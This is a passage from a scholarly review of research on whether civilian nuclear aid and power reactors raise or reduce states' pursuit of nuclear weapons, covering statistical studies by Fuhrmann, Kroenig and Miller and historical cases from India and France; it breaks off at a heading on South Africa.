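Agreements still had a positive and statistically significant effect on weapons pursuit in this test, whichever list of dates Fuhrmann used. That counts against the idea that reverse causation explains the whole pattern. But several of the variables used to predict agreements could easily affect weapons pursuit directly, including rivalry with a superpower, imports of nuclear technology by a nearby country, NPT membership, and a country's existing supply of nuclear engineers and metallurgists. A government might seek a bomb because it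 fears the United States or because its neighbor is buying reactors, even if it never signs an agreement itself. Oil prices have a similar problem, because high prices gave Iraq, Iran and Libya more money to spend on weapons.

The size of the effect also varied with the dates used. The weight on agreements was 1.70 with Singh and Way's dates and 0.57 with Jo and Gartzke's. These weights come from a different kind of model than the Cox estimates, so they don't convert into percentages the same way. The test makes a purely reversed relationship less likely, but it doesn't show how much of the link comes from aid.

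### Aid to countries facing threats

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) brought the argument to a wider audience. Fuhrmann analyzes more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and finds that countries receiving peaceful aid were more likely both to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb. The article also includes case studies of India and Pakistan. Fuhrmann concludes that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raises the risk, and urges suppliers to reconsider it. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues published critical responses in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), and Miller later found no significant link between energy programs and weapons pursuit.

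The article also found that aid had a stronger effect on countries that faced security threats. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. The dissertation's main model has no such term, so eight agreements multiply the hazard by 2.33 whether or not a country has a rival. They still add more risk in absolute terms where the risk is already high. If a safe country has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a program each year, eight agreements would raise it to about 0.23 percent. A similar country with a rival would go from about 0.97 percent to about 2.3 percent. An interaction means that aid has an extra effect on threatened countries, beyond this larger absolute increase.

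This is what we would expect if aid mostly made weapons easier to build. A government that feels threatened already has a reason to want a bomb, so it is more likely than a safe government to use its reactors and trained staff to build one. Technological momentum, by contrast, should also affect safe countries, because the pressure to build a bomb comes from scientists rather than from an enemy. Both explanations could be partly true, since nuclear scientists may find it easier to persuade a frightened government.

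Governments that both received aid and faced threats appear to have been the most likely to start weapons programs, which counts against the satisfaction claim. If civilian benefits could replace whatever a threatened government wanted from a bomb, aid should have made such governments less likely to start a program.

Fuhrmann developed the argument in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, and wrote in its subtitle that Atoms for Peace programs "cause nuclear insecurity". In *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), Gartzke and Kroenig summarize the book more cautiously, as arguing that peaceful nuclear agreements can increase the risk of proliferation. Their wording fits the evidence better, because most countries that received civil aid never started a weapons program.

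### Aid and getting the bomb

Fuhrmann's dissertation also tested whether aid helped countries acquire nuclear weapons. Each extra agreement raised the hazard of acquiring them by 12 percent with Singh and Way's dates and 8 percent with Jo and Gartzke's. But only seven countries acquired the bomb between 1950 and 2000, so these estimates rest on even fewer cases than the ones for starting a program. The results for industrial capacity show how unstable such a model can be. It raised the hazard of acquisition by 16,200 percent with one set of dates and 7,500 percent with the other, compared with 2,340 percent in Singh and Way's own study.

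Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked only at sensitive assistance, such as help with weapon design or a reprocessing plant. He counted twelve countries as recipients, each confirmed by at least two sources.

Sensitive assistance can give a country a proven design, so it doesn't have to develop its own, and foreign technicians with practical experience that is hard to learn from documents. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Assistance can also save money and speed up a program so much that other countries have little time to stop it. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona and supplied a weapon design, and Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China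 for sensitive help from the 1960s, but both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb.

Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised the hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 percent, and by 338 percent among countries that already had weapons programs. The smaller figure is more useful for the question of demand, because every government in that comparison had shown that it wanted a bomb. Those that received help were still much more likely to get one, which is good evidence that help increases ability.

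Kroenig also matched each year in which a country had received sensitive assistance with a year in which a country had not, choosing pairs that were similar in wealth, rivalry, alliances, political system and trade. The estimated effect rose to roughly 1,200 percent. But matching can only account for traits that a researcher has measured, and Kroenig had no measure of how much each government wanted a bomb.

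This omission matters because most recipients already had weapons programs. The table combines Kroenig's dates for sensitive assistance with the two lists of program starts in Fuhrmann's dissertation.

| Recipient | First sensitive assistance | Program start, Singh and Way | Program start, Jo and Gartzke | Bomb by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | 1955 | 1956 | Yes |
| Israel | 1959 | 1958 | 1955 | Yes |
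| Japan | 1971 | None | None | No |
| Pakistan | 1974 | 1972 | 1972 | Yes |
| Taiwan | 1975 | None | 1967 | No |
| Iraq | 1976 | 1982 | 1973 | No |
| Brazil | 1979 | 1978 | 1978 | No |
| Egypt | 1980 | None | None | No |
| Iran | 1984 | 1985 | 1974 | No |
| Algeria | 1986 | None | None | No |
| Libya | 1997 | 1970 | None | No |
| North Korea | 1997 | 1980 | 1982 | No |

By these dates, China, Israel and Pakistan started weapons programs before they received sensitive assistance, so the assistance can't have created their initial desire for a bomb. Nine of the 12 recipients had a weapons program on at least one list, and for each of them at least one list dates the start of the program before the assistance. Governments that wanted weapons seem to have sought this equipment.

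The dates also help explain why Fuhrmann found no robust link between sensitive assistance and the start of a program. Only Iraq and Iran received such help before starting a program, and even they did so only according to Singh and Way's dates. That is too few cases to show whether an enrichment or reprocessing plant makes a government want a bomb.

Kroenig's own result for acquisition also rests on few cases. It remains statistically significant if any one of China, Israel and Pakistan is dropped from the data, but not if any two are. North Korea, which tested a weapon in 2006, would have been a fourth case if the study had covered later years.

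Kroenig concludes that researchers should pay less attention to which states want nuclear weapons and more to which can produce them. That may help predict who will get a bomb, but it is less helpful for judging an offer of civilian benefits, which is meant to influence governments that could build a weapon but might decide not to.

Kroenig reports one of the most encouraging results for the satisfaction claim in a footnote. Countries that had ever received foreign help building a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons in every model, and the difference was statistically significant in some. Kroenig suggests that the NPT bargain may be working, with countries giving up the chance to build weapons in exchange for help with research and energy.

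There are other possible explanations. Suppliers may have avoided selling reactors to governments they distrusted, and the earliest nuclear powers had to develop their own. Even if the bargain worked, some of these governments may have given up a bomb they still wanted.

### Technical help from the IAEA

The IAEA also gives aid directly, through a program it calls technical cooperation. Gartzke and Kroenig explain that supporters believed its projects discouraged proliferation by satisfying states' demand for peaceful technology. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examines this program, so it comes closer than most studies to testing that claim, although it too measures weapons activity rather than desire.

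Brown and Kaplow separated aid projects by type. They found that countries receiving certain kinds of help, particularly with the nuclear fuel cycle, were at greater risk of acquiring nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle covers the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, including enrichment and reprocessing. Gartzke and Kroenig suggest that the IAEA might change or scale back these projects.

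If aid encouraged weapons programs mainly by making countries more interested in nuclear science, we might expect help with medical isotopes or crop research to have some effect too. A risk concentrated in fuel-cycle projects better fits the idea that aid provides useful skills. But it also fits reverse causation, because a government that secretly wanted a bomb would have more reason to request fuel-cycle help than help with cancer treatment. This problem remains even when the aid comes from an international agency, which has fewer allies to reward than a national supplier does, because the recipient still chooses what to request.

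Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber studied security guarantees, in which a nuclear-armed country promises to defend another state. These meet a different need from civilian nuclear aid. Gartzke and Kroenig report that, with improved data, Bleek and Lorber found that states with such guarantees were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The exploration result is the most relevant to demand, because a government can consider a bomb long before it can build one. Earlier studies had disagreed about guarantees, and Fuhrmann's dissertation found that an alliance with a nuclear power had no significant effect on whether a country started a program. Even if guarantees are firmly linked to fewer weapons efforts, the link might reflect fear of losing an ally, as in Gerzhoy's account of West Germany, rather than a weaker desire for the bomb.

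## Statistical studies that found no clear effect, and how the findings fit together

Fuhrmann counted agreements, which can cover anything from a training course to a reactor. In 2017 Miller counted power reactors instead and found no clear link with weapons programs. The two studies differ in which countries they treat as having civil nuclear help, and each includes at most about 15 program starts, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Neither study measured how much governments wanted nuclear weapons.

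### Power reactors and the start of weapons programs

Miller defines a nuclear energy program as at least one power reactor in operation or under construction, which excludes research reactors. By this definition, 28 countries had energy programs and never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009, including some that faced serious threats, such as Finland and Japan. Another 17 countries pursued weapons from 1954 onward. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had started an energy program before pursuing weapons. Of those five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and some scholars doubt that it ever wanted a bomb.

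For his main test, Miller used country-by-year data for 1954 to 2000, similar to Fuhrmann's. The table gives the chance that a country without a weapons program would start one. The numbers of starts are calculated from his percentages.

| Country's situation | Country-years | Program starts | Annual chance of a start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
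| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with working reactors were slightly less likely to start a weapons program, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.70). When reactors under construction are also counted, countries with a nuclear energy program were two and a half times as likely to start a weapons program as countries without one, a difference close to statistical significance (p = 0.10).

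The 0.17 percent figure is based on a single start. A second would have doubled it to 0.34 percent, above the rate for countries without working reactors. If operating reactors actually doubled the annual risk from 0.25 to 0.5 percent, we would expect about three starts in 592 country-years, but there would be about a one in five chance of seeing one or none. So the comparison can't rule out a fairly large effect.

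Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could affect their weapons decisions. Miller therefore used logistic regression, which assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (energy program) + controls

Here p is the chance of starting a weapons program in the following year, and exp(b) is the factor by which an energy program multiplies the odds. When p is this small, the odds nearly equal p. Miller ran nine models, using three measures of energy programs and three sets of controls. One set included only the passage of time, another added industrial capacity and income, and the last covered political conditions such as rivalries, alliances and openness to trade. In seven of the nine models, b was negative, meaning energy programs were associated with a lower risk. None of the results was significant at the 95 percent level.

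The result most favorable to the conventional view came from counting reactors under construction and controlling only for time. The coefficient was 1.0, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, with a p-value of 0.09. Without Iran, the coefficient falls to 0.76 and the p-value rises to 0.26. Iran is a doubtful case because work on its reactor at Bushehr had stopped during the Iran-Iraq War, when its weapons program began. Controlling for income and industry reduces the estimate further, to 40 percent higher odds for states with an energy program. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplies the odds by more than seven.

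Miller admits that the tests have limited statistical power, but he notes that most of the estimates are small and negative, and argues that a strong effect hidden by thin data should have produced large positive ones. This is a good argument against the view that reactors usually lead to bombs, but it is less convincing against a modest effect.

He also repeated the analysis with exploration in place of pursuit, and the results barely changed. Of all his tests, this one comes closest to measuring demand. If reactors had satisfied much of the desire for a bomb, governments that had them should have been less likely to consider building one, but he found no clear drop.

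### Whether energy programs helped governments get the bomb

Once a government had started a weapons program, having an energy program made little visible difference to its chance of getting the bomb. Of the nine governments with energy programs, four (44 percent) succeeded: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Of the eight without one, three (37.5 percent) succeeded: China, Israel and North Korea.

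North Korea is hard to classify. It kept its reactors secret for years, and satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to them, so they probably weren't for electricity. A foreign consortium began building power reactors there in 2002 but stopped the next year, before North Korea had the bomb. Miller therefore counts it as having no energy program. Counting it as having one changes the success rates to 50 percent with an energy program and about 29 percent without one.

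The result also depends on which dates are used for the weapons programs. With Philipp Bleek's list of programs, governments with energy programs succeeded 50 percent of the time and the others 60 percent. Counting North Korea among the governments with energy programs changes those figures to 55 and 50 percent. With Jo and Gartzke's list, governments without energy programs did better whichever group North Korea is in. The comparison depends too much on these choices to show whether reactors help a weapons program succeed. It also can't test the satisfaction claim, because every government in it had already started a weapons program.

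### The evidence for detection and costlier sanctions

Miller also looked for evidence of the two political restraints in his theory, likelier detection and costlier sanctions.

He tested detection using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had judged whether each assessment was right. Analysts underestimated the weapons program in 14.8 percent of the assessments of countries with energy programs, compared with 51.5 percent for the other countries.

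Analysts weren't much more accurate about countries with energy programs, though. About 37 percent of their assessments of these countries were correct, against 33 percent for the others. They overestimated progress in 48.1 percent of assessments of countries with energy programs, against 15.2 percent for the others. The estimates do seem to have been better for countries whose reactors were already running. An energy program appears to have made analysts more suspicious but not much better informed. Suspicion may be enough to bring pressure on a government, so the result still supports Miller's argument. The sample includes only assessments that American officials chose to declassify, which may not be typical.

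The evidence on sanctions is more direct. Among countries pursuing weapons, those with nuclear energy programs faced American nonproliferation sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 8.9 percent for those without such programs. The gap remained after Miller controlled for whether the country was an American ally or adversary, and for the period after 1976, when Congress had made some sanctions mandatory.

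Miller uses individual countries to show that the threat of losing nuclear supplies changed decisions. Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy and planned to rely heavily on reactors running on American fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear program, most said that Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it agreed not to build a reprocessing plant, and the United States threatened to cut off its own nuclear supplies to the country. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programs in the late 1970s.

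Sweden began its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s explicitly to help lay the foundation for a bomb. Its planners expected power reactors to produce plutonium as a byproduct. But the heavy water for the reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the two countries' cooperation agreement. A reprocessing plant would have had no commercial justification until 1975. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that light-water reactors made more financial sense, although these required American enriched uranium and American inspections. The United States had kept the price of that fuel low to encourage this choice.

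Miller calls these easy cases for his theory because all the countries were friendly with the United States. Threats to withdraw military protection and foreign aid also mattered a lot in Taiwan and South Korea. Even so, the cases show that reactors can give suppliers real influence over a country's decision about nuclear weapons.

These cases don't show that reactors made anyone want a bomb less. The Taiwanese officials gave in to protect their supply of electricity and fuel. They didn't conclude that Taiwan was safer, or that a nuclear industry had given it the standing they had hoped a weapon would bring. Miller suggests that Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden would arguably have acquired nuclear weapons without timely intelligence and the threat or use of American sanctions. If he is right, those countries still had a strong desire for nuclear weapons when their governments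 held back from acquiring them.

The four countries that got the bomb while running energy programs had less to fear from sanctions. France faced none, because it built its bomb before China's 1964 test led Washington to take a harder line. South African leaders believed that ending the weapons program wouldn't lift sanctions that were also a response to apartheid. Washington imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign policy goals took priority.

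American leverage through reactor exports has also declined. By 2017, American companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. Miller cites research suggesting that competition among suppliers can weaken the conditions they place on exports. He advises Washington not to insist that buyers publicly renounce enrichment and reprocessing, since they can buy from Russia instead. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, judges that stricter safeguards and other kinds of American influence can make up for much of the lost trade. He is more worried that governments are learning to protect their economies from sanctions and no longer trust American promises.

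### Why agreements and reactors give different results

Researchers disagreed about Fuhrmann's findings well before Miller's article. In the 2010 correspondence by Bluth and colleagues, Fuhrmann answered criticism from Christoph Bluth, Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor.

Some important countries are classified differently depending on whether a study counts nuclear agreements or energy programs. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, including Iraq and Libya, which both pursued nuclear weapons. In Fuhrmann's analysis, these two can count as evidence that aid leads to weapons programs, provided the agreements came first, while in Miller's they are countries that sought a bomb without an energy program. Because so few weapons programs began, reclassifying even two countries can change the result.

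The lists of weapons programs differ too. Miller used an updated version of Singh and Way's list that adds Australia, Egypt and Syria. None of the three countries had a power reactor, so each addition weakens the link between reactors and weapons. But this can't be the whole explanation, because he also found no significant effect when he used Jo and Gartzke's dates or Bleek's and controlled for income and industry.

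Fuhrmann's main model controls for NPT membership, while Miller's main models leave it out, along with cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance and a country's own nuclear resources. Miller reasons that an energy program might lead to a bomb through these factors. If reactor programs train engineers who make a weapons program more likely, then comparing only countries with equal numbers of engineers would hide part of the reactors' effect, a problem statisticians call post-treatment bias. Leaving these controls out should make a link between reactors and weapons easier to find, which strengthens Miller's case that there isn't a large one. Adding NPT membership or other measures of nuclear capacity didn't significantly change his results.

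Fuhrmann's and Miller's estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. Fuhrmann estimates that each agreement raises the risk of starting a program by 11 percent, so three agreements would raise it by about 37 percent. Miller's estimate of 40 percent higher odds, after controls for income and industry, is about the same size. Only Fuhrmann's estimate is statistically significant, and barely so, but that doesn't mean the two conflict. Several of Miller's other estimates are negative, so the similarity doesn't confirm Fuhrmann's figure.

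Miller reconciles the findings by arguing that political restraints work better on energy programs than on smaller forms of aid. Shutting down a country's power reactors does much more economic damage than ending a research agreement or technical help from the IAEA. Both kinds of aid give scientists useful skills, but a training program leaves suppliers with little to withdraw later, while a fleet of reactors makes the government depend on foreign fuel. This would explain why agreements might raise the risk of a weapons program while reactors have almost no net effect, even if neither kind of aid changes how much governments want a bomb.

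An average can also combine aid that speeds up a weapons program with aid that slows it down. Miller cites a chapter in which Montgomery, who helped assemble the intelligence data, examines cases where assistance impeded nuclear programs. The risk also may not keep rising as a civil program grows. A country with one research reactor is far from being able to build a bomb, while a country that has run a complete fuel industry for decades has already passed up many chances to build one. Weapons programs could be most common between these extremes. A model in which every agreement raises the risk by the same percentage would not capture that pattern.

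### Reverse causation and other hidden differences

If states built reactors because they already wanted weapons, reactors would look more dangerous than they are. The order of events suggests that interest in weapons often came first. Before they began building power reactors, France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan had started weapons programs, and Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia had considered a bomb.

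Miller compares a country's reactors in one year with weapons programs that start the next year, so a reactor that arrives after a program can't count as its cause. But the one-year gap doesn't help if the desire for a bomb came before both the reactor and the program. A government might privately decide it wants a bomb, build a reactor, and start a weapons program five years later. In the data, the reactor would seem to lead to the program, although the desire for a bomb led to both. Fuhrmann's two-equation test addresses this problem more directly, but it relies on doubtful assumptions.

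Suppliers' choices could create the opposite error, making reactors look safer than they are, if suppliers refused to sell to the governments most likely to seek weapons. Miller found little sign of this. He cites efforts to block power reactors in Libya and Iran, but only the one in Libya succeeded, and both countries had already started weapons programs. Fuhrmann found that nonproliferation norms seem to have had little influence on suppliers' choices, and commercial pressure may weaken screening further. Lantis found that economic competition shaped suppliers' offers at least as much as strategic goals did during the surge of agreements in the "nuclear renaissance" of the early twenty-first century.

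Countries that build reactors may differ from others in ways that affect their interest in weapons. Miller found that they were more likely to have nuclear-armed allies, which might reduce their need for a bomb. Some of his models control for these alliances, but having a formal alliance doesn't show how safe a government feels.

Solingen's theory raises a similar problem, because outward-looking governments may both buy reactors and avoid weapons. Miller replies that countries with energy programs traded less than other countries, relative to the size of their economies, and were less likely to receive American aid. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, explain why trade figures are a poor test of the theory. South Korea's leader, Park Chung-hee, adopted an outward-looking economic strategy in 1964, when the country still traded very little,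 so trade figures would not have shown the change.

### How much the statistics explain

These problems affect most statistical research on why countries seek nuclear weapons. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier researchers had considered significant. Extreme bounds analysis reruns a model with many combinations of other variables to see whether a result holds. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees, which can pick up complicated patterns that a simple equation misses. Most of the variables did not explain the existing pattern of weapons programs well, and even more of them failed to improve predictions.

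There is reason for caution about both Fuhrmann's positive result and Miller's null result. Solingen and Malnight point out that researchers have proposed more explanations than there are cases, and that a weak correlation doesn't prove that a variable has no effect. They add that observations from different countries and years aren't independent. Argentina in 1968 and Argentina in 1969, for example, are nearly the same observation, so a dataset with thousands of rows contains far less evidence than it appears to.

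Some of the measures are also crude. Jo and Gartzke's index of nuclear capacity uses indirect signs such as uranium deposits and electricity production. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, notes, drawing on criticism by Sagan, that the index rated Trinidad and Tobago as more capable of building a bomb than North Korea in 2001.

Researchers studying the NPT have met the same difficulty. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington research center CSIS, examines whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all. An effect is "identified" if the data could, in principle, separate it from other explanations. For civil aid, researchers would need some governments to receive reactors and others not to, for reasons unrelated to their security, politics or interest in weapons. Nobody can run such an experiment,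 and cases where this happened naturally are hard to find.

No study since 2020 appears to have settled the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) addresses the related question of how to reverse the programs of states already seeking weapons. Using data from 1945 to 2012, it finds that lasting cooperation was more likely to do this than coercion. This offers some support for using benefits as an inducement, but cooperation may not have caused the reversals, since governments already losing interest in a bomb may have been easier to cooperate with.

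Researchers are left reanalyzing the same few programs because new cases are rare. Miller noted in 2024 that a new nuclear power had appeared about once every seven years on average, and that none had appeared for more than 15 years.

### What country-year data cannot show about demand

If one government with a new reactor loses interest in a bomb and another still wants one but holds back only to protect its fuel supply, both are coded as zero for pursuit in every year. The claim that civilian benefits reduce the desire for weapons is true of only the first government, but no statistical method can distinguish the two from those zeros alone.

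A country recorded as never pursuing nuclear weapons may still have wanted them. West Germany is one of the 28 countries that, by Miller's count, had energy programs and never pursued weapons, yet in Gerzhoy's account it sought the bomb until American pressure stopped it. Demand can also go unrecorded when countries hedge. Miller cites figures showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programs. Some of these countries probably wanted only fuel, and others wanted to keep the option of a bomb.

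Successful threats of sanctions are also hard to see. Discussing Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) note that leaders anticipate sanctions when deciding whether to seek a bomb. A government that expects severe sanctions may never start a program, so there are no sanctions to record and the government looks like one that never wanted a weapon.

The simplest argument for exporting reactors is that most countries with them don't build bombs. Lovering and Tariq (2026), in *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports*, observe that more than 30 countries have commercial nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons. We can't tell from this comparison how many countries with reactors would have wanted a bomb without them, or how many still want one.

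In principle, researchers could distinguish governments that were satisfied with civilian nuclear benefits from those deterred by a supplier's leverage by checking which ones sought weapons after the supplier lost that leverage. There have been too few weapons programs to test this statistically, but records of what officials said in private, like those of Taiwan's 1977 meeting, can at least show why a particular government held back.

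## Case histories of atomic energy agencies that lobbied for or against the bomb

Archives can show who asked for a bomb, when they asked and what arguments they used, so they are the best evidence on whether a country's nuclear establishment lobbies for weapons, an idea central to Sagan's domestic politics model. That idea counts against civil nuclear aid only if the atomic energy agency pushed for a bomb, its pressure changed the outcome, and foreign aid gave the agency its influence. Case histories are limited, however, because governments still keep many files secret and retired officials tend to describe their own roles favorably.

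### India's agency and its foreign suppliers

India had a nuclear agency before it had foreign reactors. In 1944 the physicist Homi Bhabha asked a family trust for money to start a research institute, which opened the next year (Sarkar 2022, *Ploughshares and Swords*). India's Atomic Energy Act of 1948 put a new commission under the prime minister's direct control and let the commission withhold almost anything from parliament as a state secret. Hymans (2011) points out in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* that India, a democracy, was strongly against nuclear weapons when it did this.

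Bhabha, who ran the commission, may have wanted a bomb early on. According to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*, an Indian diplomat recalled asking him in 1951 why he wasn't planning one. Bhabha replied, "The old man won't let me", meaning Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru. The Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves* instead describes Bhabha as cautious, based on his declassified letters. In 1960 he told Nehru that India should make its own plutonium and use it only for peaceful purposes. Neither source settles what Bhabha wanted, since the diplomat was relying on memory and Bhabha was writing to the man who had forbidden a weapon.

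Foreign aid made this agency much larger. In August 1954, the same month the United States relaxed its nuclear export law, Nehru created a Department of Atomic Energy with Bhabha in charge. Britain supplied drawings and fuel for a small reactor. In 1956 Canada agreed to build CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor near Bombay, as development aid, and the United States provided the heavy water for it. CIRUS ran on natural uranium and produced plutonium. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes.

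To separate the plutonium, Bhabha's department bought reprocessing designs in 1959 from Vitro International, an American company whose predecessor had worked on the wartime bomb project. Indian engineers built the plant themselves, so no safeguards applied to it. It began operating in May 1964. By the middle of that year, the department had replaced the Canadian fuel in CIRUS with Indian fuel, which Bhabha said was free of Canada's safeguards.

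State Department analysts noticed the operators were changing the reactor's fuel every six months. That was unusually often for such a reactor and suited producing weapon-grade plutonium, though research and training could also explain it. The analysts thought India had already paid most of the capital costs of a small weapons program. India therefore had most of what it needed for a bomb before China tested one.

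### The scientists and the decisions of 1964 to 1974

China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. Eight days later, Bhabha said on Indian radio that nuclear weapons could deter a much stronger state and that they were cheap. He put the cost of 50 two-megaton hydrogen bombs at about $31 million. Nuclear Weapon Archive traces the figure to an American price of $600,000 for a device meant for Project Plowshare, a program to study nuclear explosions for mining and digging harbors. Fifty devices at that price come to $30 million, which leaves almost nothing for plants to make the nuclear material or aircraft to carry the bombs. The following January, Bhabha told an American visitor that making and testing one crude device would cost about $10 million.

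Few politicians could check Bhabha's cost estimates. Supporters of a bomb used them in parliament against the new prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, who said India was too poor for nuclear weapons. Shastri did question the estimates, and Bhabha later agreed they were too low, according to India Environment Portal's *Shastri gets his way on nuclear policy*.

Some politicians and foreign ministry officials, like the scientists, wanted a response to China. At a meeting of Shastri's party in early November, most speakers favored a bomb. Later that month the foreign ministry's China division wrote a paper calling for "some kind of a counterblast to the Chinese bomb". An official who leaked it to the American embassy said that many people in the ministry's lower and middle ranks supported it, but that senior officials had rejected it.

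On November 27 Shastri defeated a motion in parliament to build nuclear weapons, but he also made a concession by saying that Bhabha had persuaded him of the value of "nuclear devices" for digging tunnels and clearing mountains. Abraham and Ramana, who recount this announcement, think it created the momentum that led to India's 1974 nuclear test. The CIA saw it as a political compromise. Opponents of the bomb could say that policy hadn't changed, while its supporters knew that research on explosives would continue.

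Bhabha died in January 1966, and his successor, Vikram Sarabhai, was less enthusiastic about the bomb. Sarabhai died at the end of 1971, which Sarkar says removed a key impediment for the scientists who wanted to set off a device. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, then at the height of her power after India's victory over Pakistan, approved the test. India exploded a device on May 18, 1974, and called the explosion peaceful.

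George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) emphasizes the scientists' interests and, like Sagan, argues that they used weapons work to justify their budgets. The rival explanation is that India feared China. In 1965, while India was at war with Pakistan, China threatened to attack India's eastern border, and in 1967 it tested a hydrogen bomb. In May 1967, after touring foreign capitals to ask about nuclear protection, Gandhi's secretary advised her not to give up the right to build nuclear weapons, "guarantee or no guarantee".

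The security explanation doesn't fit the timing well. India waited almost ten years after China's first test, then set off a single device soon after winning a war against Pakistan. Practical problems may explain some of the delay. An Indian ambassador told French officials in 1974 that India had been ready since 1967 but that circumstances had held it back, and faults at the reprocessing plant later left the scientists short of plutonium. Sarkar also argues that the victory over Pakistan didn't end the government's fears, because China and Pakistan were supporting rebels in India's border regions.

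Bhabha's career suggests how the two explanations fit together. If the 1951 story is true, he had wanted a bomb for 13 years but made no progress until China tested one. The Chinese test made a bomb politically thinkable, and the scientists then offered a version ministers could accept. *Nuclear Programs and Policies* goes further, arguing that India's early security situation hardly justified Nehru's nuclear ambitions and that they would have failed without Bhabha and a few other scientists.

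### An American attempt to satisfy India

In the early 1960s American officials came close to deliberately testing the satisfaction claim. They expected China to build a bomb and believed India would want one mainly for prestige, so they looked for a peaceful achievement to take its place. In 1963 the American ambassador, John Kenneth Galbraith, wrote that India's self-esteem required "something of comparable magnitude" in peaceful atomic energy. That August the United States agreed to sell India two large power reactors for a site at Tarapur, with a government loan expected to be $80 million. NASA donated India's first research rocket, and a State Department report proposed more "dramatic projects".

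In June 1966, Indian officials told visiting American scientists that this approach missed the main problem. V. C. Trivedi, India's representative in disarmament talks, said prestige and security both drove countries toward the bomb, but prestige was much easier to deal with. Sarabhai said security was his main concern and that it was "callous" of the great powers to stay out of disputes such as India's. India refused to sign the NPT in 1968.

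The projects may still have delayed a bomb by using scarce scientists and money, as some American officials hoped. The Tarapur reactors also gave the United States some leverage, because they needed American enriched uranium. But there is little sign that the projects changed what the Indian government wanted.

### France's atomic energy commission

France created its commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, in October 1945, eight years before Atoms for Peace. *The creation of the atomic energy commisariat* takes the founding as evidence that Charles de Gaulle was determined to restore France's position by getting a bomb. De Gaulle left office a few months later, and a run of short-lived governments followed. *Political Designs* says the commission's leaders alone ran the nuclear program through the early 1950s.

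The commission did not always favor a bomb. Its first high commissioner, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist, and French communists increasingly opposed military uses of the atom. The government dismissed him in April 1950 and gradually removed other communists. It then concentrated power in the post of administrator general, as Reflets de la physique's *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* explains. Pierre Guillaumat took that post in 1951 and planned for energy and defense together. Politicians therefore helped create the pro-bomb agency that later influenced them.

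In 1952 parliament approved a five-year plan for plutonium-producing reactors at Marcoule in southern France. Li argues in *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* that the commission chose plutonium for civilian reasons, including cost and the amount of uranium available, and that this choice indirectly supplied the plutonium for the later bomb. Guillaumat also defended the military option abroad by fighting a proposed European defense treaty that would have limited France to 500 grams of plutonium a year, according to Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire*. The first Marcoule reactor alone could make about 10 kilograms.

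Prime Minister Félix Gaillard signed an order in April 1958 for a bomb test in 1960, weeks before de Gaulle returned to power. Lawrence Scheinman showed in *Atomic Energy Policy in France under the Fourth Republic* (1965) that de Gaulle, who usually gets the credit for the French bomb, was continuing policies that government agencies had already made. Driggs (1966), in *Book Reviews : Atomic Energy Policy in France Under the Fourth Republic*, thought Scheinman showed this clearly.

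The commission kept the option open as governments changed, but it wasn't the only reason France wanted the bomb. In *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, Vaïsse (1992) thinks that competition with France's allies mattered more than any enemy threat, and that the decision became clearer after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon an attack on Egypt.

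### South Africa's peaceful explosives

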